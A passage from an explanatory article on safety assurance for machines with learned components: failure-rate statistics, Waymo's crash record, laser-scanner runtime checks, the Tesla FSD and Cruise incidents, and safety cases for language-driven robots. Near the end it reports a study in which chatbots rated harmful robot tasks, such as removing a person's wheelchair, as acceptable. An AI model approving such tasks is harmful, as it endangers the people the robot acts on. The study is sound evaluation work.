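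The same problem affects the illustrative cart. Its detector is allowed to miss 500 people in a million encounters if the laser scanner stops the cart in 99 of every 100 encounters in which the detector misses someone. To show by counting that the scanner is this reliable, the team would need about 300 encounters in which the detector missed the person and the scanner stopped the cart every time. At 500 misses in a million, collecting 300 would take 600,000 encounters, and the scanner was supposed to make a test of that size unnecessary.

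The team could test the scanner with the detector switched off, which is much quicker. But it would have to argue that the people the detector misses are no harder for the scanner to detect than anyone else. Butler and Finelli accept this kind of argument for electrically isolated hardware, because there are physical reasons to expect its parts to fail independently. They found no comparable reason to expect this of programming mistakes.

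### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied these statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

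Showing an improvement usually takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the driverless cars, the number of miles needed is about

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a 20% reduction in deaths takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Detecting a 5% reduction takes 215 billion miles.

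Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so tests based on injuries need far fewer miles. The corresponding figures are 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that a system matches human drivers, and 161 million miles to show that it is 20% better.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release. That was fair in 2016, when Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. But they based their headline figures on the assumption that driverless cars are only slightly safer than people. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they beat the human average, counting each death as a separate event. A large commercial service can drive that far in a few years.

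### Adding operation to earlier confidence

The zero-failure formula ignores everything the team knew before the carts started running. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, uses conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can honestly supply. The conservative version needs only one or two statements from the assessor, then uses the probabilities that fit those statements and are worst for the safety claim.

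Suppose that before operation begins, an assessor is 90% confident that the cart's detector misses at most one person in a million. The assessor says nothing about where in that range the rate lies, or what it might be otherwise. The worst case puts the whole 90% at exactly one in a million, and the other 10% just above the limit of five in a million, where a detector that fails the requirement is hardest to expose. After *n* encounters without a miss, the probability that the detector meets its limit is at least

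0.9e^(−0.000001n) / (0.9e^(−0.000001n) + 0.1e^(−0.000005n))

This probability reaches 95% after about 187,000 encounters, less than a third of the 600,000 that the zero-failure formula requires. If the assessor is only 50% confident at the start, the number rises to 736,000, which is more than the formula requires. The formula limits the chance that a detector with a failure rate right at the threshold would pass, while the Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this particular detector is good enough.

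A single miss during operation could destroy the assessor's confidence completely. In the worst case, the assessor's 90% confidence is all confidence that the miss rate is exactly zero, which one miss would disprove. Zhao and colleagues therefore also set a lower limit on how small the failure rate could be.

The method is an improvement because it makes assessors state their earlier confidence openly and doesn't let them gain from vague assumptions. But someone still has to justify the 90%. Long experience with similar devices might justify it for a simple electrical cut-out. For a learned person detector, the tests available before release are far too weak to justify 90% confidence in a miss rate of one in a million, so the method saves the least testing in cases like the cart's, where the team needs that saving most.

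### Waymo's 271 million miles

The best evidence against pessimism comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

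| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Most of the counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated here from the counts, with the human rate treated as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

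The human rate comes from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, and covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. It also raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

Waymo's researchers published this method in peer-reviewed journals. The largest of those studies covers 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

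A company that studies its own product has an interest in the answer, so independent work matters more here. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), at the crash-testing body IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with crashes involving human drivers in police records. They first read the descriptions of driverless-car crashes that companies must send to the federal government, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

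IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes, and chance variation in that count alone is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

The method probably favours human drivers, because it counts every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were, and about half of all crashes never reach the police. However, it relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven, because companies don't have to publish their mileage.

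These results don't contradict Kalra and Paddock. Waymo's improvement is much larger than 20%, injuries are much more common than deaths, and the company now runs about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). More importantly, Waymo drove these miles after it had removed the human driver. The results are evidence that removing the driver turned out well for injuries, but they weren't available when Waymo had to decide. Waymo says it uses its safety case to judge whether a new release is safe enough.

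The results don't contradict Butler and Finelli either. At an average of 25 mph, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours, less than 1% of the 3 billion hours that the aviation target would require. That is still enough to measure the difference between a large fleet's crash rate and that of human drivers, because human drivers crash relatively often.

### Objections to the comparison

The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain, and Waymo acknowledges that the national figure of 32% may be wrong for its cities. But removing the correction only lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%.

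The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%. This is a good answer, since empty seats can't explain that fall.

Infobae also reports a more serious criticism, that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the results mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. According to Waymo's page, such braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, which are about a quarter of all crashes. Automatic braking would therefore prevent about an eighth of all crashes, far fewer than 82%.

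A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, so newer cars explain little of its advantage over human drivers. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Being safer than the average driver benefits the public, but it is a lower standard than being safer than a careful driver.

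According to Infobae, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. Totals do hide detail. Rear-end crashes, for example, fell by only 48% and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. An average can also hide a fault in one situation, such as the behaviour around school buses that led Waymo to recall its software.

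Waymo's measured safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its largest, while IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes of all reportable kinds, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco. If police there record few minor crashes, human drivers will look safer than they are.

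### Deaths, new software and new roads

The evidence on injuries is strong, but Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. At the national rate in the RAND study, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths. Waymo's comparison contains three crashes that caused serious injury or death, but Waymo doesn't report how many were fatal.

Waymo would fall just short of RAND's 275 million miles even with no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. These figures are rough because the national rate includes freeways, motorcycles and country roads.

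A 95% fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same mistakes cause both. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulation itself, and reconstructions of past human crashes can't reveal deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

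Software changes weaken the evidence further, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. An earlier total on its page was 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The current total implies about 46 more in the next 200 million miles, roughly half the earlier rate. If Waymo counted both totals the same way, its cars have probably become safer, and the pooled figure understates how safe they are now.

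The same pooling could hide a change for the worse. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. If a new release caused as many injuries as human drivers, that much driving would quickly reveal it. But a release twice as deadly as the national average would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a death.

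A new city raises a similar problem. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and by the zero-failure formula, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have no serious crashes 15% of the time. Atlanta's record alone is therefore weak evidence of a reduction there, although the results from the other cities make one more believable. Waymo operates in more than ten cities, according to Infobae, but the comparison covers only five.

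Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five cities gets much snow, so even 271 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about driving on snowy freeways.

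## Independent checks and safe stops while the machine runs

Waymo could measure injuries over 271 million miles because it already had a large fleet on the road. A team with twenty of the illustrative warehouse carts would need 30 years to show by counting that its person detector is good enough on its own. Engineers usually respond by relying less on the learned component. It plans the route, steers and finds people early, while a simpler, independent check can override it and stop the machine when the machine is about to break a safety limit. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance because part of the safety argument depends on what happens while the machine runs.

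### How a laser scanner stops the cart

On the example cart, the check is a safety-rated laser scanner. It sends out pulses of infrared light in a flat fan a little above the floor and times their reflections to measure the distance to whatever they hit. The scanner has no machine-learned components and doesn't distinguish a person from a pallet. If anything solid enters a set area in front of the cart, called the protective field, the scanner cuts the motors and applies the brakes.

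The field has to be longer than the distance the cart needs to stop. For speed *v*, reaction time *t*, deceleration *a* and a safety margin *m*, its length is

L = vt + v²/(2a) + m

Suppose the scanner and brakes take 0.3 seconds to react, the brakes slow a loaded cart by 1.5 metres per second every second, and the team adds 0.3 metres for measurement error and brake wear.

| Speed (m/s) | Travelled before braking (m) | Travelled while braking (m) | Margin (m) | Protective field (m) |
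|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Hard stops from full speed wear the brakes and may shift the load, so the scanner also has a longer warning field. When something enters it, the cart slows gently to 0.5 m/s, and the protective field shrinks as the speed drops. If the cart slows by 0.5 m/s every second, it travels 0.45 metres before reacting and 2 metres while slowing. It still needs its 0.53-metre protective field after that, so the warning field must be about 3 metres long.

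The team can measure all these quantities, and an assessor can check the arithmetic in a few minutes, but no comparable check is possible for the detector. The result holds only under the conditions assumed in the calculation. If a wet floor halves the braking, the cart needs 1.95 metres to stop, and it is still moving at about 0.8 m/s when it hits a person who was standing at the edge of the field. If someone steps out from behind a rack 0.8 metres ahead, the cart hits them at about 1.1 m/s even on a dry floor.

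The calculation also assumes that people stand still. The cart takes 1.3 seconds to stop from full speed, and in that time someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 metres. A field that allowed for this would be about 3.6 metres long, and with a field that long the cart would hardly move in a busy aisle.

More complicated machines use the same principle. The check must step in before the machine reaches the limit, while its emergency action can still work. On fighter aircraft, the US Air Force's Auto GCAS continually calculates the path of an emergency climb, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and takes control if any further delay would make the climb fail. It guards against failures of the human pilot, who may have lost consciousness.

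An independent check can prevent harm only if it is switched on while the machine runs. The Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB reported that Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking on. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results should be treated with some caution because Volvo was testing its own product, but they suggest that the car had a working safeguard and that the crash was probably avoidable.

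### What the scanner adds, and how shared failures remove it

The detector's looser limit of 500 misses in a million assumed a scanner that fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is an encounter in which it has to act. Suppose the team can justify a better figure of once in 1,000. If the scanner and the detector fail independently, the detector's miss rate *p* must satisfy

0.2 × p × 0.001 ≤ 1/1,000,000

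p ≤ 0.005

The detector can now be allowed to miss five people in a thousand instead of five in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, the team needs about 600 encounters without a miss (3/0.005, by the zero-failure formula), which would take ten hours if they staged one a minute. They would need 600,000 encounters if the detector worked alone.

The whole gain from a second sensor depends on the two failing independently. Two sensors on one cart can fail together, as separately written programs can. A stack of pallets can hide someone from both, and a knock from a forklift can misalign both if they share a bracket. Both may also miss someone who leans into the aisle from a rack, because the camera captures only part of the body and the scanner's flat fan of beams passes underneath.

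Write β for the share of the detector's misses in which the same cause also defeats the scanner. When the detector has missed someone, the scanner then fails with probability

β + (1 − β) × 0.001

| Share of detector misses with a shared cause | Misses the detector is allowed, per million encounters | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 455 | 6,600 |
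| 10% | 50 | 60,000 |

If only one detector miss in a hundred has a cause that also makes the scanner miss, the scanner relaxes the detector's limit by a factor of 91 instead of 1,000. If one in ten does, the factor is about 10.

Improving the detector may then achieve very little. Suppose it misses 1,000 people per million encounters, and ten of those people are also hidden from the scanner. The detector and scanner fail together in about 11 encounters per million, more than twice the permitted five. The team retrains the detector and cuts its misses to 100 per million, but the ten hidden people are still among them. Joint failures drop only to about 10.1 per million, a reduction of 8%. A lower speed limit at blind corners or a rule about where staff may stack pallets would reduce the risk far more.

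The best argument for a small β is physical. The scanner supplies its own light, so a dark aisle doesn't affect it, and neither does a lack of kneeling people in the detector's training pictures. The team would have to explain, for each likely failure of the detector, why the scanner should still work. A designer can also avoid having to argue for a small β by giving the detector no credit in the safety case. The scanner must then meet the limit of five in a million by itself, and the detector only helps the cart move more smoothly and quickly.

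### Can a guard do without learned perception?

*Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, published in EHS Today in July 2026, argues for keeping learned components out of safety functions entirely. Its author, who has a business interest in the subject, accepts AI for navigation and route planning but wants the system that stops the robot to follow "defined, verifiable logic rather than probabilistic judgment". That system would monitor distance, speed and emergency conditions without relying on the navigation model's interpretation of the scene. The author also recommends that warehouse operators ask vendors what happens when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

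This is sound advice for a slow cart, although the article overstates the contrast between logic and probability. It recommends asking for a safety system's performance level, which is itself based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The scanner's advantage is that engineers can justify their figure for that probability.

A simple check also enforces only the limits that somebody thought of. EHS Today reports that in 2018 a robot in a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. A laser scanner would not have prevented the accident. According to the article, the robot did what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying.

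In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, argue for limiting trust in machine-learned components. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore guard a learned component with a hierarchy of less complex systems, some of them built and checked by conventional methods. They contrast this with a "trustworthy" perspective, which tries to provide assurance for the learned component itself.

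Their main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that a guard often has to perceive the world too. The cart's scanner avoids this because a slow cart can reasonably stop for anything. A car travelling at 70 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², needs about 33 metres to stop. If it braked for every solid object within that distance, it would brake for parked cars, oncoming traffic and the signpost on the outside of every bend. To be usable, the guard has to determine which objects matter and where they are going, which is the task engineers used machine learning for in the first place. Auto GCAS avoids the problem because the ground stays still and the aircraft carries a map of it.

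Part of the guard can still be simple, ordinary code that uses the positions and speeds of everything nearby to calculate whether a gap is long enough or a planned turn is safe. But this code can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the list of objects it is given.

Developers of self-driving cars therefore tend to check learned perception with more learned perception. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed combining several perception systems based on different sensors, so that developers could validate each one with far less driving than the complete system would require. This reduction in driving depends on the same multiplication as the cart's, and shared failures can undermine it in the same way. Camera and radar systems respond to different physical signals, so there is good reason to expect them to make different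 mistakes. But if both learned from recordings of the same streets, the same rare situations may be missing from their training data.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives are necessary and that there is a continuum between them. Where a guard needs learned perception, they look for ways to rely on it less, such as using diverse systems or dividing the operating domain into very small pieces, which they call micro-ODDs. Each claim about perception then covers only a narrow set of conditions. For the illustrative cart, one piece might be a single straight aisle with the lights on.

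The disagreement arises mostly because the sources have different machines in mind. If a machine can stop for any object without causing danger or becoming useless, its developer has little reason to put a learned component in the final safeguard, and some rules restrict this anyway. For cars travelling at speed on public roads, EHS Today's advice would rule out almost every driverless model, including Waymo's, which have a much better injury record than human drivers.

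### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A team can also check what goes into the learned component. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues explain that it belongs in a safety case because safety claims apply only within the operating domain, and in a complex environment it isn't obvious when the machine has left that domain. They use the term broadly, to cover invalid inputs, uncertainty in the model and unsafe outputs such as a dangerous plan. Ordinary faults can also produce unfamiliar inputs, as in one of their examples, a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that uses Fahrenheit.

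Most methods score how unfamiliar each input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest uses the model's own confidence, but neural networks can assign high confidence to pictures unlike anything in their training data. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. SMIRK's filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It learned to do this on its training pictures, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike those it was trained on.

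Some dangerous inputs closely resemble the training data. Hodge and colleagues count road signs as out-of-distribution for a model if they are rare in the training pictures, but also if the pictures contain them and the model still does not learn them, for example because the developers chose the settings that gave the best overall score. A method that only compares new pictures with the training pictures will have trouble detecting signs of the second kind.

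Researchers usually measure these methods by AUC, which here measures how reliably they score unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. They also often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through. This is a reasonable way to compare methods in a laboratory, but at that threshold 5% of familiar inputs cause a false alarm. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, which at 5% would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

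The team can raise the threshold, but the method then misses more unfamiliar inputs. The table shows this for an invented method with an AUC of 0.95, assuming the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

| False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar pictures caught |
|---|---|
| 1,800 | 75% |
| 60 | 27% |
| 1 | 4% |

Despite its high AUC of 0.95, this method would be nearly useless if it were limited to one false alarm an hour. Unfamiliar pictures are also rare. If they make up one picture in 10,000, only about one alarm in 670 is genuine, even at the most sensitive of these settings.

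The team could ignore an alarm unless it lasts for five pictures in a row. This filters out few alarms that have a lasting cause, such as a new poster on the wall, which may set off the alarm in every picture until the cart has passed it. Waiting for the fifth picture also takes 0.4 seconds, during which the cart travels 0.6 metres at full speed.

False alarms also weaken a check over time, because people stop responding to them. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Warehouse Safety*, which reads as though a vendor wrote it, describes forklift drivers who lose their sense of urgency when warnings sound constantly. Designers react similarly. Uber's car in Tempe had the one-second delay because of needless braking.

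The right response to an alarm depends on the machine. To avoid ghost braking, SMIRK ignores any object that its filter flags as unfamiliar, as sometimes happened with the construction worker. The illustrative cart can instead slow down when a picture looks unfamiliar. A needless slowdown in a warehouse only causes a delay, so out-of-distribution detection suits a machine like the cart much better than it suits SMIRK.

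### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Some systems respond to an alarm by prompting a person to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system despite its name, and the driver has to be ready to intervene at any moment. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras, and to warn the driver.

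The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. It had identified nine, one of them fatal, when it closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that NHTSA is examining whether six more crashes are related.

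A late warning is nearly useless at high speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake. The car covers 58 metres in those two seconds and another 60 while braking hard, so the warning has to come when the vehicle is at least 118 metres away, or about four seconds at that speed. In thick fog, the vehicle may not be visible from that distance, so the system has to warn about the fog itself.

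Tesla began work on an update to the degradation system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which cars.

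The investigation has moved to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis, which NHTSA (2026) says will assess whether the system can detect its own degradation and alert the driver in time to respond. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and issue an alert, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. It also asked for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and appeared to still be open in mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

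NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. People crash in fog and glare too, and NHTSA is still asking Tesla for the mileage needed to convert the nine crashes into a rate that can be compared with theirs. The true number of crashes may be higher than nine, because NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

Even so, the design has a shared cause of failure. If the cameras are the only sensors, poor visibility impairs the same cameras that have to detect it. The driver is the remaining safeguard, and drivers pay less attention when a system usually works without their help. Digital Trends describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators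 haven't confirmed that FSD was on, but if his account is right, a warning on the screen would not have helped him.

### When the safe manoeuvre does the harm

Every check needs a safe action to fall back on. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

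Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision and therefore ordered the car to leave the lane instead of staying where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that one of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the system did not classify or track them. The car stopped when it did because the software detected abnormal wheel speeds and treated them as a vehicle fault.

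The fallback therefore depended on perception. To choose correctly between staying still and pulling over, the car needed its perception system to identify what it had hit and locate the person, but that system had just lost track of her. A simpler rule of staying still after any contact with a person or an unidentified object would have avoided the dragging, though it would also leave more cars blocking traffic.

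Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so test driving was unlikely to expose the fault. Someone could have found it by asking, for each type of collision, where the person might be when the car starts to move again.

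Even cutting the power is dangerous for some machines. A two-legged robot, for example, may fall on somebody. The illustrative cart has a smaller version of this problem, because its locked brakes would hold it in place if it shut off its motors with a wheel on someone's foot or with someone pinned against a rack. The safety case would have to include a brake release that a nearby worker can reach, and the team would need to test whether one person can push a loaded cart away by hand.

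## Machines in which one learned model makes most decisions

The learned component in the illustrative warehouse cart only finds people, and ordinary code handles the braking. In some newer machines, a single model makes most decisions. Roboticists call whatever chooses a machine's next action a "policy". The forum post *Open questions in physical AI safety* defines a vision-language-action (VLA) policy as a model that maps observations and language instructions directly to motor commands. In end-to-end driving, one model similarly turns sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking.

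Large pre-trained models can also do smaller jobs in a robot, such as recognising objects or breaking the instruction "clear the table" into steps. A safety case therefore has to state which decisions the model makes.

### Testing without a detector or a task list

Suppose the example warehouse replaces its cart with a two-armed wheeled robot that is controlled by one VLA model and takes spoken instructions from staff. With the old cart, the team could measure how often the detector missed a person and work out the risk from that. The new model's only output is movement. If the robot drives towards a kneeling person, the team can't tell from the output whether the model failed to detect the person, misjudged the distance or gave too much weight to the instruction.

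The team can still stage encounters and count how often the robot stops. But every test of the complete behaviour needs a real or simulated run. The team can no longer use easier tests on stored pictures, because each movement changes what the camera sees next.

There is also no fixed list of tasks. If staff can ask for any of 500 products to be sent to any of 40 places, there are 20,000 possible tasks, even before counting the different ways to word a request. *X2Real* (2026), which presents a simulation benchmark, argues that average success on a few fixed tasks is not enough to evaluate a general-purpose robot, and that the evaluation must also cover new objects, surroundings, instructions and robot bodies. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulation benchmark, gives robots the same task in vague, ordinary and specific wording, because a general model should do equally well with all three.

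The operating domain also becomes harder to specify. "Staff on foot, lights on" was a good enough description for a cart that only drives along aisles. For a robot that handles whatever people hand it, someone also has to think of each limit on what it may lift, heat, pour or cut.

### The SimLingo safety case

SimLingo is a model that drives a simulated car using camera images, follows instructions in ordinary language and comments on what it is doing. Yu and colleagues used it to try out their safety-case patterns for such models.

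They started with a hazard analysis of the kind carmakers use. They listed five functions: processing the camera images, reaching the destination, commenting on the driving, keeping the model's actions aligned, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They considered how each function could fail in nine situations, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. For each hazard, they rated how severe it was, how likely it was and how easily somebody could control it. They then set safety goals for the most serious hazards.

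Many of the hazards come from the passenger's instructions. A car told to reverse might hit a pedestrian because it didn't check properly. An instruction to accelerate, overtake or turn can be equally dangerous at the wrong moment. But a car that refused every instruction would be useless, so Yu and colleagues extended the analysis to "safe events", in which the car should obey. They did this partly because a car that ignores reasonable instructions may collect too many penalty points in the simulator.

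The top claim in the safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. This claim covers a narrow context: the car drives in the CARLA simulator, other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, and the camera is the sensor. The claims below it are about SimLingo's functions, including that it rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. Yu and colleagues divide these two claims by driving situation until each part is small enough to support with evidence.

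Their procedure looks for that evidence in the system's existing documentation. This may be enough to show how the argument fits together, but a claim like "rejects dangerous instructions while reversing" needs a count of failures in tests. If testers gave the model 100 dangerous instructions in each of the nine situations and it rejected them all, the zero-failure formula would support a failure rate of no more than about 3% in each. Even after those 900 tests, the rate could still be far too high for a real car.

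Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, conflicting sensor data and the handling of uncertainty to future work. Leaving out ambiguity is a large gap because ordinary speech is often ambiguous. For example, "Pull over here" could mean the kerb, the bus stop or the cycle lane.

A more basic weakness is that refusing an unsafe instruction and braking can fail together. Yu and colleagues point out that the safety of an instruction depends heavily on context. An instruction to reverse is safe in an empty driveway but dangerous when a child is behind the car. If the model doesn't detect the child, it will probably accept the instruction and then fail to brake. The refusal therefore adds little protection against a perception failure, and a safety case should not count it as a separate barrier.

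SimLingo's running commentary has a similar limit. Yu and colleagues value such explanations because they help passengers understand the car and feel safer. But the same model produces both the commentary and the driving, so developers would have to show that the commentary matches what determined the car's movements before an assessor could treat it as evidence.

### Language models asked to approve dangerous tasks

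In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested how well four general-purpose language models, all available as chatbots in December 2023, recognised dangerous instructions. They described 31 harmful robot tasks and asked each model to judge whether each task was acceptable and rate how feasible it was. Four of the tasks, such as identifying criminals by their appearance, were also impossible to do properly.

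| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

The last column can exceed four because it combines answers from two versions of the questions. Every chatbot accepted at least one harmful task. The only task all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, without permission.

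Azeem and colleagues count a single failure of any kind as proof that a model is unsafe for general use on a robot. That standard is reasonable for the first column but less convincing for the second column, because a chatbot that rates a harmful task as feasible may be right that a robot could do it. The researchers treat such a rating as a form of approval, but a robot could give it and still refuse the task.

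The researchers ran each version of the questions only once, on models that are now almost three years old, and the tests involved no robot movement. The counts are therefore a poor guide to current models. They do show that the wording of the developers' own question matters, because the overall share of errors fell from about a fifth to about an eighth when the researchers also asked whether each task was acceptable. Even a perfect score would have proved little, since a model that wrongly accepts 9% of such tasks would still get through 31 of them without a mistake about one time in twenty.

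King's College London's statement about the study, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), includes the researchers' warning that language models should not be the only systems controlling a physical robot. People have continued to connect language models to robots. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave several language models control of different bodies, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. They wanted to find out whether the models' strengths carry over to robotics, which is a separate question from whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

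Google says its model Gemini Robotics 2.5 can identify hazards, refuse dangerous instructions and ask a person for help, according to the Romanian news report *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* from Știrile ProTV. The same report mentions earlier research by Robocurve, in which robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests. That result is a reason for caution about robot models in general, but it can't show whether Google's claims about its newest model are right.

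### How often robot models succeed

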